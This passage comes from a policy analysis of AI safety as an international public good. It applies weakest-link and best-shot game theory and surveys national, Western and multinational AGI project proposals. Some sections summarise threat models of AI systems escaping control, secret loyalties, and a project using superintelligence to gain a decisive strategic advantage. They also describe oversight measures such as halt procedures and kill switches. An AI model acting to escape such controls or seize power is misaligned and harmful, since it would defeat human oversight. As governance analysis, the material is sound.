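If everyone chooses 10, each player receives 20 − 10 = 10. A player who drops to 9 lowers the group's minimum to 9 and receives 18 − 9 = 9. If everyone chooses 4, each player receives 4, and a player who moves to 5 alone receives only 8 − 5 = 3. Nobody gains by moving away from the others, whatever level they share, so the group can settle at any level from 0 to 10. Game theorists call each such outcome a Nash equilibrium.

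All ten players would prefer that everyone choose 10, but a player who chooses 10 loses 10 if even one other player chooses 0. If 10 and 0 are the only options, choosing 10 is better on average only if there is more than a 50% chance that all nine others will choose it too. If the nine decide independently and are equally likely to choose 10, the player has to be about 93% sure of each of them. With only one other player, being more than 50% sure would be enough.

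The players therefore need assurance, or good reason to believe that the others will do their part. Each player already wants to contribute if the rest will, whereas in the ten-country example a government gained 7 by staying out whatever the others did, so someone had to change its payoffs. Barrett makes a similar distinction between greed, the hope that others will contribute, and fear, the worry that one's own contribution will be wasted because others do not contribute.

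Assurance can come from watching others act. Varian shows that if two parties choose in turn and the second can see the first's choice, they reach the best equilibrium, because the first knows that the second will match any effort up to its own preferred level. Players can also commit in advance. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) examines binding rules for responding to other players' choices, and finds that the rule "match the lowest effort among the others" solves the trust problem in weakest-link games. Such commitments are most useful when effort brings little net benefit. If players received only 1.1 times the minimum effort instead of twice the minimum, a player who contributed 10 while the other contributed 9 would end up with 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, less than if both had done nothing.

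Money still matters if the weakest party is poor or gains little. In Varian's model, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of supply, because it stops first and the others gain nothing by doing more than it does. Assurance that the others will contribute will not lead that party to do more than it wants to, so the others have to help pay, as some governments did for smallpox.

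### How AI safety divides up

AI safety consists of several goods, and whether one state's effort is enough varies between them. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises a review of collective action on AI, which argues that how hard it is to get good outcomes depends partly on whether one actor or a combination of actors determines them.

In a 2016 essay for AI Impacts, Wulfsohn applied Barrett's scheme to AI. He assumed that governments would lead the development of superintelligence, through state projects and control over private firms, although companies led AI development at the time. He classed solutions to two technical problems, giving a system the intended values and keeping it under control, as single-best-effort goods. As with asteroid defence, one country might find it worthwhile to provide them alone. He expected governments to make a substantial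 attempt to solve both problems if they were not racing one another.

He classed protection against capture as mutual restraint. A government that controlled a superintelligence might use it to benefit its own country or political allies, either by giving the system values that favoured them or by directing its actions. The world is protected only if every government able to do this refrains.

The two goods affect each other. If governments expect the first superintelligence to serve only its owner, they have reason to race to build it, and may then neglect the technical work that one of them would otherwise have done. AI Impacts therefore argues that the success of the technical work depends partly on restraint. Wulfsohn suggested that a treaty or a taboo might secure that restraint, noting that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is weaker for capture, because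 everyone would know if a state used a nuclear weapon, but a government could give an AI system partisan values without outsiders noticing.

Blomquist and colleagues made a different division, using three of Barrett's kinds:

- Standards for assessing safety need aggregate effort, with many countries helping to develop and apply them.
- Monitoring is a weakest-link good, because unsafe development in any country could endanger all of them.
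- Technical breakthroughs are best-shot goods. Their examples include formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets a specification.

Both classifications treat technical discovery as something one state could supply. Wulfsohn adds a concern about what governments might do with a working system, while Blomquist and colleagues add a focus on the routine work of preventing accidents.

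How to classify standards is debatable, since Barrett treats many of them as coordination problems, which need little enforcement. A shared format for reporting AI incidents would fit his category, because each country gains from using the format that others use. But a requirement to test a model for six months would not fit, because a country may prefer that only its rivals comply.

Barrett describes a case where governments turned a costly requirement into something closer to coordination. Early agreements limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but the limits were hard to enforce. In the 1970s governments instead required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could turn away ships that did not. As more ports enforced the rule, shipowners gained more by complying. By late 2003 the countries in the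 agreement accounted for almost 97% of the world's shipping tonnage.

Governments might do something similar by admitting only AI systems that have passed a visible safety check. But a tanker has to enter ports to earn money, whereas a military laboratory can develop a dangerous model without selling it abroad.

### Discovery and adoption

One state may discover how to make an AI system safe, but other countries are protected only if every developer of dangerous systems uses the method. Deflecting an asteroid, by contrast, protects everyone without anyone else having to act. Vaccines are a closer comparison. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin developed the polio vaccines in one country, but eradicating polio requires every country to stop its transmission.

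Blomquist and colleagues partly recognise this when they say that solutions should be distributed globally, but a developer that receives a method may still decline to use it. That decision depends largely on how burdensome the method is to use.

Suppose that three states each have one AI developer, and that a disaster caused by any of them would cost every state 100. One state has published a method that makes a developer completely safe, but adopting it costs 15 in delays and lost performance. The table shows how much a state reduces its own expected losses by adopting the method, depending on what the other two do:

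| Chance that a developer without the method causes a disaster | Neither of the others adopts | One adopts | Both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 9 | 90 |

For example, at 90%, a careful state saves only 0.9 if neither of the other states adopts the method, because a disaster is almost certain anyway. If both adopt it, the careful state removes the last danger and saves 90.

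At 10%, no entry reaches the cost of 15, so no state adopts the method, whatever the others do. If all three adopted it, each would save 27.1 and pay 15. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and the remedy is to share costs or penalise those who stay out. At 90%, a state adopts only if both of the others do. The problem is then very close to a weakest-link one, and the states mainly need assurance that the others will adopt. At 50%, a state adopts if at least one of the others does.

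A costly method can turn a best-shot problem into a weakest-link one only if a single careless developer is very dangerous. If each developer poses a smaller danger, adoption suffers from ordinary free-riding. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is may also disagree about which of these problems they face.

A cheap method spreads more easily. If the method cost 5, every state would adopt it whether the chance of disaster was 10% or 50%, without needing to trust the others. Publishing it would then be nearly enough, and the best-shot description would be roughly right.

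The evidence is mixed on whether making systems safer makes developers less competitive. Chan and colleagues think that developers who spend more time collecting data for this purpose are plausibly less competitive, though they note that this depends on how much customers reward safety. Developers have a commercial reason to adopt safety methods that also improve performance, such as training on human feedback. But states have the most reason to keep those methods from rivals, so governments may be least willing to publish the methods that developers would adopt most readily.

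Some developers may also be unable to use a method they have been given. Blomquist and colleagues point out that certain safety measures require advanced capabilities. A less advanced developer might need engineers or computing power from abroad, much as poorer countries needed outside help to eliminate smallpox.

Adoption also has to last. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. President Trump rescinded it after taking office. A state deciding whether to bear the cost of a safety method has to consider whether other governments will still require it after their next elections.

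Technical safety could be a best-shot good even if other countries did not adopt the method. Wulfsohn raised the possibility that whoever controlled the first superintelligence could shape the world as they wished, and so might be able to stop everyone else from building unsafe systems. Adoption would then no longer be a problem, but other countries would have to rely on that actor not to abuse its power.

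### The number of capable developers

More developers mean more chances to discover a safety method and more organisations that have to use it. Suppose that each developer has a 10% chance of discovering the method and, once somebody has published it, a 95% chance of applying it properly. If all these chances are independent, the results are:

| Capable developers | At least one discovers the method | All apply it, once published | Both happen |
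|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 90% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 77% | 32% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% | 39% |
| 20 | 88% | 36% | 31% |
| 50 | 99% | 8% | 8% |

In this example, the world does best with about ten developers. That number comes from invented percentages, but the opposing effects are general. Varian finds that when effort is easier for some parties than for others, adding parties makes a system more reliable if the sum of their efforts matters and less reliable if the minimum matters. This is because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is unusually easy and someone for whom it is unusually hard.

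*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the unilateralist's curse to AI companies. When several actors can each take a risky step and each judges the danger imperfectly, adding more actors makes it more likely that one will underestimate the danger and go ahead, even if they all mean well. Ten laboratories might correctly decide that a model is too dangerous to release, but an eleventh could sincerely believe it was safe and release it.

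The number of researchers need not match the number of developers. If 20 teams looked for the method but only five developers had to apply it, the chance of overall success in the example would be 68%, compared with at most 39% in the table. States could fund safety research widely, including in countries without leading AI companies, while limiting the number of organisations that build the most dangerous systems.

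The developers' location also matters. If all five were in one country, its government could require each of them to use the method. Varian shows how the law can help with a weakest-link good. A court sets a standard of due care and makes any party that falls below it pay for the resulting harm, which can make it worthwhile for each party to meet the standard if the others do. If the five developers were in five countries, five governments would have to agree to the same standard, and any one of them could exempt its developer.

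## Provision by a single state

A single state can supply AI safety in three ways. It can run a national AGI project, taking over the development of the most powerful systems much as the United States took charge of developing the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. It can regulate the companies that build such systems. Or it can pay for research and testing that other countries can also use.

The European Union's AI Act is a current example of regulation. The EU has 27 members, but for the largest models it has one law, one market and one regulator, so a foreign developer deals with it much as it would with a single state. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model, fine a large developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and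 require it to withdraw a model from the European market. The rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company trained it.

European rules often spread because global companies find it simplest to follow them everywhere, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Suppose a developer earns 100 in Europe and must spend 30 on safeguards to stay there. It will comply. It can then use the safeguards worldwide and lose 10 in sales to customers who dislike them, or spend 20 to maintain a second, less restricted version for other markets. A single version is cheaper, so people in Brazil and Japan get the protection too. If using the safeguards worldwide would lose it 25 in sales instead, the developer would keep two versions, and Europeans would still be exposed to dangerous uses of the less restricted one abroad.

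Britain supplies research and testing through its AI Security Institute, which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. The institute tests leading models, sometimes before release, and publishes many of its findings. In December 2025 it reported on tests of more than 30 models, and its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried. British taxpayers paid for the tests, and any government could read the report. But the institute relies on developers, most of them American, for access, and although it can warn other countries about a weakness, it has no power to make a foreign company fix it.

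### The case for one state

Britain's spending looks generous if each country gains only a little from its own contribution, but a large country may gain enough to pay for safety out of self-interest. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Suppose that an AI catastrophe would destroy a tenth of a year's output in every country, and that a programme costing $1 billion a year lowers the yearly chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. The programme saves an average of $3 billion a year for a country with an output of $30 trillion, about that of the United States, and $30 million for a country with an output of $300 billion. A hundred of the smaller countries would together gain as much as the large one, but none of them would pay for the programme alone.

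Blomquist and colleagues describe how a great power could set and enforce safety standards that mainly serve its own interests, keep its technological lead, and still make other countries safer. They warn that great powers deciding separately may provoke one another into racing, which would reduce the benefit.

Responsibility is also clearer when one government is in charge. If a national project causes an accident, its government cannot easily blame a partner. Blomquist and colleagues worry that describing AI safety as everyone's responsibility could let the leading states and developers avoid their own. One government can also act quickly, if sometimes clumsily, as the US did in June 2026 with its order against two Anthropic models.

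Secrets are easier to protect when fewer organisations hold them. If five developers each have an independent 5% yearly chance of losing their model weights to a thief, the chance that at least one loses them is about 23%. A single project with the same 5% risk would be much safer. It would lose that advantage only if its size and importance attracted enough attacks to raise its risk above 23%.

Finally, a country that is well ahead can use part of its lead to be more cautious. With a one-year lead, it could stop for six months to test a worrying system and still be first. Whether it would depends on its leaders and on how fast they think their rivals are moving.

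### What a centralised US project would need

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asked what would make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it should exist. One possible legal basis is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct supplies of materials and services for national defence. If the government took up the computing power needed to train a leading model, it might in effect prevent anyone else from training one, though lawyers dispute how much the act would allow.

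Several of the seven safety features the paper proposes concern how a project would stop. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, but longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. One precedent is Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. The president could also order an immediate stop.

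Hastings-Woodhouse would give the main decisions to a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would grant the board legal authority to approve or forbid the training of larger models and their use inside the project. The technical teams would have to present a safety case before training began, after its first stage, before internal use and before any expansion of a model's permissions. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Since nobody yet knows how to make a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses would probably be necessary.

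An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the rules, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. The separation is meant to prevent people who want the project to continue from biasing the estimates. A geopolitics division would track rivals and prepare for events such as the theft of model weights, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power. The project would also need a plan for using AI to automate research, with limits approved by the board.

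The remaining feature is research on verifying international agreements, probably at one of the Department of Energy's laboratories. Hastings-Woodhouse would place this work outside the project's secret core, so that American researchers could collaborate with foreign ones. If the project found that it could not build AGI safely, its government would need a way to check that other countries had stopped too.

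One clear advantage of a single project in this scheme is that it can apply one threshold for pausing to all domestic work, though not to foreign projects. Its board would be American and, even if independent of the project's managers, could give little weight to risks to people in other countries.

### One Western project or several

Centralisation might also create dangers that the competing companies do not. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares one project with several in terms of racing, security and the concentration of power.

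A single project would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. The gain could be modest, because regulation can also slow a race and competition sometimes improves safety. For example, companies examine each other's systems for flaws and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

The effect of a centralised project on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution. But bureaucracy might slow the project down, and China might centralise its own efforts in response. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it harder to pause when a pause mattered most.

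Forethought thinks a single project's model weights would be harder to steal but a more tempting target. It expects centralisation to protect the weights better against weaker groups than against China, which would have the resources and a strong motive to keep trying. The US government could also protect several projects, or require them to protect themselves.

The strongest objection to one project is the power it would hold. Competing companies have to sell advanced systems to the public to keep up with one another, but a monopoly could keep its best systems for itself. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. A single project would also be closer to the president than any one of several competing projects would be. Officials could promise to share access and accept checks on the project,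 but Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring those promises once it became very powerful.

Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", though it stresses how uncertain this is. The conclusion would weaken if only a central project could keep its weights secure, if regulation failed to restrain competing companies, or if China could not speed up much in response. It also depends on whether AI systems with the wrong goals are a greater danger than concentrated power. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from such systems below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept more concentrated power in return for a small improvement in safety. Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them.

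### How much safety one state would choose

Even a privileged group supplies less safety than the world needs, because it counts only its own benefit.

Suppose that a state is about to release a system with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. The catastrophe would cost the world 100, of which the state itself would bear 25. Each month of testing costs the state 3 and lowers the risk, but by less each time:

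| Month of testing | Risk afterwards | Benefit to the state | Benefit to the world | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 5 | 20 | 3 |
| Second | 10% | 2.5 | 10 | 3 |
| Third | 5% | 1.25 | 5 | 3 |
| Fourth | 3% | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

The state tests for one month instead of the three that Samuelson's condition requires. It then releases the system with a 20% chance of disaster. Other countries bear three-quarters of the expected loss but had no vote on the release.

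Other countries could offer to pay for more testing. Two more months would cost the state 6 and bring it only 3.75 in benefits, so it would need at least 2.25 in compensation. The other countries would gain 11.25, so they could pay this and still come out ahead. But they would have to agree on how to share the payment, and then check that the state had done the tests. Single-state provision therefore works best when the first units of safety provide most of the benefit. When later units matter too, other governments have a reason to take part.

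The example assumes that delay harms only the state doing the testing. If other countries are waiting for medicines or cheaper energy from the system, the best testing period may be shorter than three months. But those countries may not get the benefits, because a government that spent heavily on AGI could reserve them for its own citizens, sell them at a high price or offer them only to allies.

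If one state tries to develop AI both safely and first, its rivals may race rather than accept its lead, and the world could then have two hurried projects.

### From an AGI project to a world government

The most extreme version of this worry appears in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note published that January. It argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, even if nobody had planned one. The argument has four steps:

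1. The project learns how to make its AI systems follow the instructions it chooses. Someone has to choose them, and the most obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would then control its present and future systems.
2. AGI takes over AI research and improves itself so quickly that superintelligence soon follows. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.
3. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate the whole world. The project might automate almost all of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed or prevent them from developing superintelligence of their own.
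4. Unless others act quickly, the project decides what happens to the world. It could hand power back, for example by publishing its model weights, but it would be free not to.

The second and third steps depend on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Fast progress gives rivals less time to respond. A long run of progress produces a wider gap in abilities, while a short one may end before the gap matters. The project also has to make most of this progress itself, because a supplier it depends on can demand something in return. Forethought says that nobody knows how fast, large or concentrated the explosion will be, but that current evidence cannot rule out high values for all three.

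Forethought considers an AI project run by a private company the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government has far more military and police power from the start and can take the project over. A government project faces no such authority at home, but other countries could still threaten war or withhold parts needed to make advanced chips until it shared its model weights.

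The need for chips is a good reason to doubt the third step. The United States depends on foreign companies for much of its supply, including ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. A project that needed new chips to grow would therefore need continued cooperation from several other countries. This dependence would matter less if the project could reach superintelligence by improving its software alone, using chips it already had. Factories and armies also take time to build, although Forethought expects superintelligence to shorten that time considerably.

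Forethought's 2024 comparison of Western projects offers another objection, suggesting ways to prevent the leader from gaining a decisive advantage. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its systems. The law could require it to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. According to the comparison, such measures, done well, could make the danger very small. But they are easier to imagine for a company, because a government running its own project would have to enforce them against itself.

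If each step is uncertain, the whole chain is less likely than any single step. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the project can control its systems, a 40% chance that progress is fast and sustained enough, a 50% chance that it is concentrated enough, and a 50% chance that nobody stops the project in time. Multiplying these gives 7%. The true figure could be higher because the steps are linked. Very fast progress, for example, would also make it harder for anyone to intervene. If the project failed at the first step, the world might face a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

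The note argues only that the possibility of a world government strengthens the case for a government project over a private one, and for control by several democracies over control by one state. These conclusions are weakly held. If several democracies shared control and one became authoritarian, the others could resist. Even if a world government is a remote possibility, a country that feared permanent domination might steal the project's model weights, cut its own safety work or bomb the data centres. Forethought therefore recommends giving countries outside the project major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. A state acting alone would find it especially hard to make those assurances credible.

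### The US position in late 2026

The United States, the country best placed to act alone, has so far left most of the work to its companies. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Under the order, federal agencies are to work with companies to defend information systems and protect American technology from theft (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). The order also led to a testing scheme, finalised in August. Companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026).

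The main statement of policy came on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed what the administration calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The text, much of which appears in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, commits each company to four layers of control:

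- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed

These steps are voluntary for now, but the signatories added that it may eventually make sense to turn them into law. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", and that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

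The promises may still have some legal force. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that broadly welcomes the accord, points out that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that breaks a public commitment. The institute also objects that the accord leaves the government's role undefined, so companies cannot tell when officials might intervene or with what powers, a problem Anthropic had already faced in June.

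The administration has since added a timetable. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the administration's AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October. The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates with them, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies face no penalties for missing the dates.

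Under this arrangement companies still decide how much safety to supply, and a company takes even less of the world's loss into account than a government does. In the testing example, a developer that would bear 1 of the 100 in damage would gain only 0.2 from the first month of tests and would skip it, unless customers, courts or officials gave it another reason to wait. The accord may give it one, since an auditor's bad report would embarrass a company that ignored it. But the government has little ability to check independently whether the audits are any good. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports a similar criticism, that the US government will depend on companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems itself.

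Trump has also shown little interest in using the American lead to proceed more cautiously. On the day of the accord, he said that the country was "leading by a lot" and promised never to stifle the technology. Days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he cited the lead as a reason not to cooperate much further, asking, "Why would I want to do anything?"

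His government has been more willing to work with partners to protect technology. On 15 November the United States and nine other countries, including Britain, India and Japan, signed a declaration on securing advanced AI's supply chains. The signatories also proposed a working group on the security and resilience of AI itself, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The same month, six other governments backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, in which developers promise some independent testing, early warnings and shutdowns when systems go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, but the United States and China did not.

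## Proposed arrangements among several governments

Several governments acting together could supply some of the safety that a state considering only its own benefit would not provide. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a review that mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions. But states have agreed mostly to soft law, meaning commitments that no court can enforce.

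The most important difference between the proposals is whether the members would produce safety knowledge or build AGI. Suppose ten governments fund a laboratory that publishes ways to test AI models. A government that dislikes the research programme loses at most its contribution, and it can still use the results. The members have to agree on little more than a budget and a director.

Building an AGI would require the same ten governments to share a great deal of power, unlike producing knowledge together, which requires little. They would have to decide whose instructions the AGI follows, who may use it and when to stop training it. A government outvoted on these questions could end up facing a system more powerful than its own army, so each government will want a say in the main decisions and some guarantee that another member cannot seize the system.

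### A joint safety research project

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains an early proposal for producing safety knowledge through an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and on ITER, the international nuclear fusion experiment. The project would have its own engineers and a large supply of computing power, and would recruit leading researchers to make advanced systems more reliable and harder to misuse. Agreements with AI companies would give the researchers access to the companies' models.

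Perceptions of AI risk vary around the world, so Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments to lead, along with AI companies and civil society groups. Membership would widen later so that developers elsewhere would recognise and use the research. Participants would pool contributions to offset the usual undersupply of a public good. Ho and colleagues asked for exceptional leaders but did not set a voting rule.

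The project would publish its safety findings for everyone, as a public good. To attract members, it would use its commercially valuable inventions as a club good, which members could own jointly or license cheaply, as at CERN.

Ho and colleagues had two main doubts. One was whether companies would grant enough access, since a visiting researcher might copy a model's weights, collect its answers to imitate it, or learn how to build a similar one. Some research needs less access. Testers can often work through the same interface customers use, and people who study a model's inner workings need weights but may not need those of the newest model.

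The other doubt was whether the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies building the systems. Suppose a researcher does 10 units of useful work inside a company and 8 outside it. Moving 100 researchers to the project would lose 200 units, and the project would have to attract 25 people new to safety to make up the loss. Ho and colleagues suggested joint appointments as a partial remedy. They left open whether the project would be the best way to pursue safety research.

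They also described three other institutions, which would need increasing amounts of shared power:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on risks and benefits, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance. States could refuse to import AI from countries it had not certified.
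- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems and share them with countries that lack them. Ho and colleagues were unsure that it could do this without also spreading dangerous abilities.

The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's scientific panel already do some of the Commission's work. National safety institutes also test models together, though each uses its own staff and budget.

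### An Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan for building AGI jointly is named after Intelsat, a treaty organisation that set up a global satellite communications network. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) explains that Intelsat's member countries were shareholders, with votes that depended on how much they invested and how much they used the system. The United States dominated it at first, but other countries gained power over time.

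Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes, a group of countries that already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Companies and other governments could buy in later. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes that the United States would refuse, but it would encourage China to join later. It also leaves out Taiwan, to make China more likely to join.

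The members would divide ownership as follows:

| Owner | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

The founders would invest in proportion to their shares. If every investor paid the same price per share and the project needed $90 billion, the United States would contribute $52 billion, the other founders $15 billion and later buyers $23 billion. Countries in good standing would together receive their tenth of the shares free.

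Votes would also follow equity, but companies would have no votes. The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits the second requirement.

The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would agree not to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations unless the project approved. At a sustained 400 trillion operations a second each, 100,000 advanced chips would take about 290 days to reach that limit. Members training an approved model would also accept checks that they were not giving it a meaningful ability to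 automate AI research.

Half the data centres would be in the United States, whose government might be tempted to take them over once AGI existed. Forethought therefore suggests kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could reach. It would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine founders agreed. Forethought proposes this only if it is technically feasible, a condition that may be hard to meet because a data centre has to use the weights whenever it runs the model.

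A country outside the project would be in good standing if it verifiably stayed below the training limit and did not attack members. It could then buy access to some of the project's models and trade in AI products, and the members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

Countries in good standing would also receive a share of the profits. Half of the reserved 10% would be divided equally among them and half according to population. If 180 countries qualified, a country with 1% of their combined population would own about 0.08% of the project and receive roughly $780 million from a profit of $1 trillion. But a seat on the board would require more than 1% of the investment, so most of these countries would receive income but have no seat.

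These arrangements would be temporary. The members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

Forethought's main reasons for a joint project are that a project with no close competitor could slow down or pause at dangerous moments, and that no single country would control superintelligence. It prefers a group of democracies because each would fear domination by the others and insist on checks. It considers this more feasible than a UN-led project, but less legitimate and less likely to include China, whose exclusion could lead to a race.

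Forethought calls the note work in progress, expects many of the details to be wrong and describes the founding group as "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It also worries that bureaucracy would lead to bad decisions and that well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less.

Much larger training runs would also bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts this in exchange for more control over the final stages, including the ability to stop. This is a bad trade if the members fail to use that control or if a rival stays close behind, because their spending will only have brought the danger sooner.

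### A partnership of bridge powers

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership without the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. They define "bridge powers" as countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing power that lack the scale to keep up with the best systems alone. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%.

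Abecassis and colleagues warned that a bridge power using foreign systems depends on suppliers who can cut it off, but that it may fall behind economically and militarily if it limits its use of those systems. Seven months later, the American order of June 2026 cut off British customers' access to two Anthropic models.

Training costs favour cooperation because a model costs the same to train however many countries use it. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading computing cluster about $21 billion. Twelve countries splitting the cost of the run equally would each pay about $550 million for the same model. The projections are uncertain, and Abecassis and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5–10 billion as early as 2026.

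The founders would choose the members and the voting rules. Countries could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and might receive rights to use the models in proportion to their contributions. Appointed managers would run a few central sites under the members' oversight, with enough freedom to avoid the long negotiations that slowed some earlier joint projects. Other countries could take part as research partners.

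Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about recruiting because, by their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left home for American employers, and the partnership would have to persuade them to return. It would also need American chips and probably much more investment. Abecassis and colleagues reply that even a partnership that never matched the best systems would leave its members with skilled people, good data and useful infrastructure.

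They reject the cheaper option of relying on models whose weights are free to download, because security agencies may stop developers from releasing the most capable ones and licences can forbid military use.

Safety is one of the partnership's aims and part of its appeal to researchers who distrust secretive companies. But most of the benefits would go to members, who would gain guaranteed access to AI, economic growth and more influence in negotiations. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that the partnership could become a global public good by showing that countries can develop AI responsibly together. This claim is weaker than the one for published safety research, because outsiders would be safer only if other developers followed the example. The partnership would also add an organisation able to build dangerous systems, and it would have no authority over American or Chinese projects.

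### A universal arrangement under the United Nations

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* argues for including every country. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work for the World Internet Conference. Most contributors belong to Chinese institutions and companies, but some are from Brazil, Sri Lanka and the Arab ICT Organization.

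Their central concern is which countries have a say in AI governance. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and only seven took part in all of them. Most of the absent countries were in the Global South. When a few rich countries write the standards, others have to bear the cost of complying with rules they didn't shape. A universal body would give a vote to countries like those in the earlier testing example, which bore most of the expected loss but had no vote on the release.

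The contributors also make an argument based on equity. Africa has less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and the processors needed for AI often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much, relative to income, as they cost developed countries. A country without specialists or equipment can do little with a vote on technical standards, so there is good reason to combine representation with aid.

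A third argument, about safety itself, relies on the weakest-link rule. The contributors call it the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. The rule favours wide membership if many countries can build dangerous systems.

The UN General Assembly would give the proposed UN platform its mandate. The platform would coordinate the UN's existing AI work, set standards and oversee how states apply them. International conventions could gradually make some duties binding. Poorer countries would have lighter obligations and receive help from funds set up through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. In an emergency, states would act together to suspend hazardous research, restrict funding or halt a dangerous deployment.

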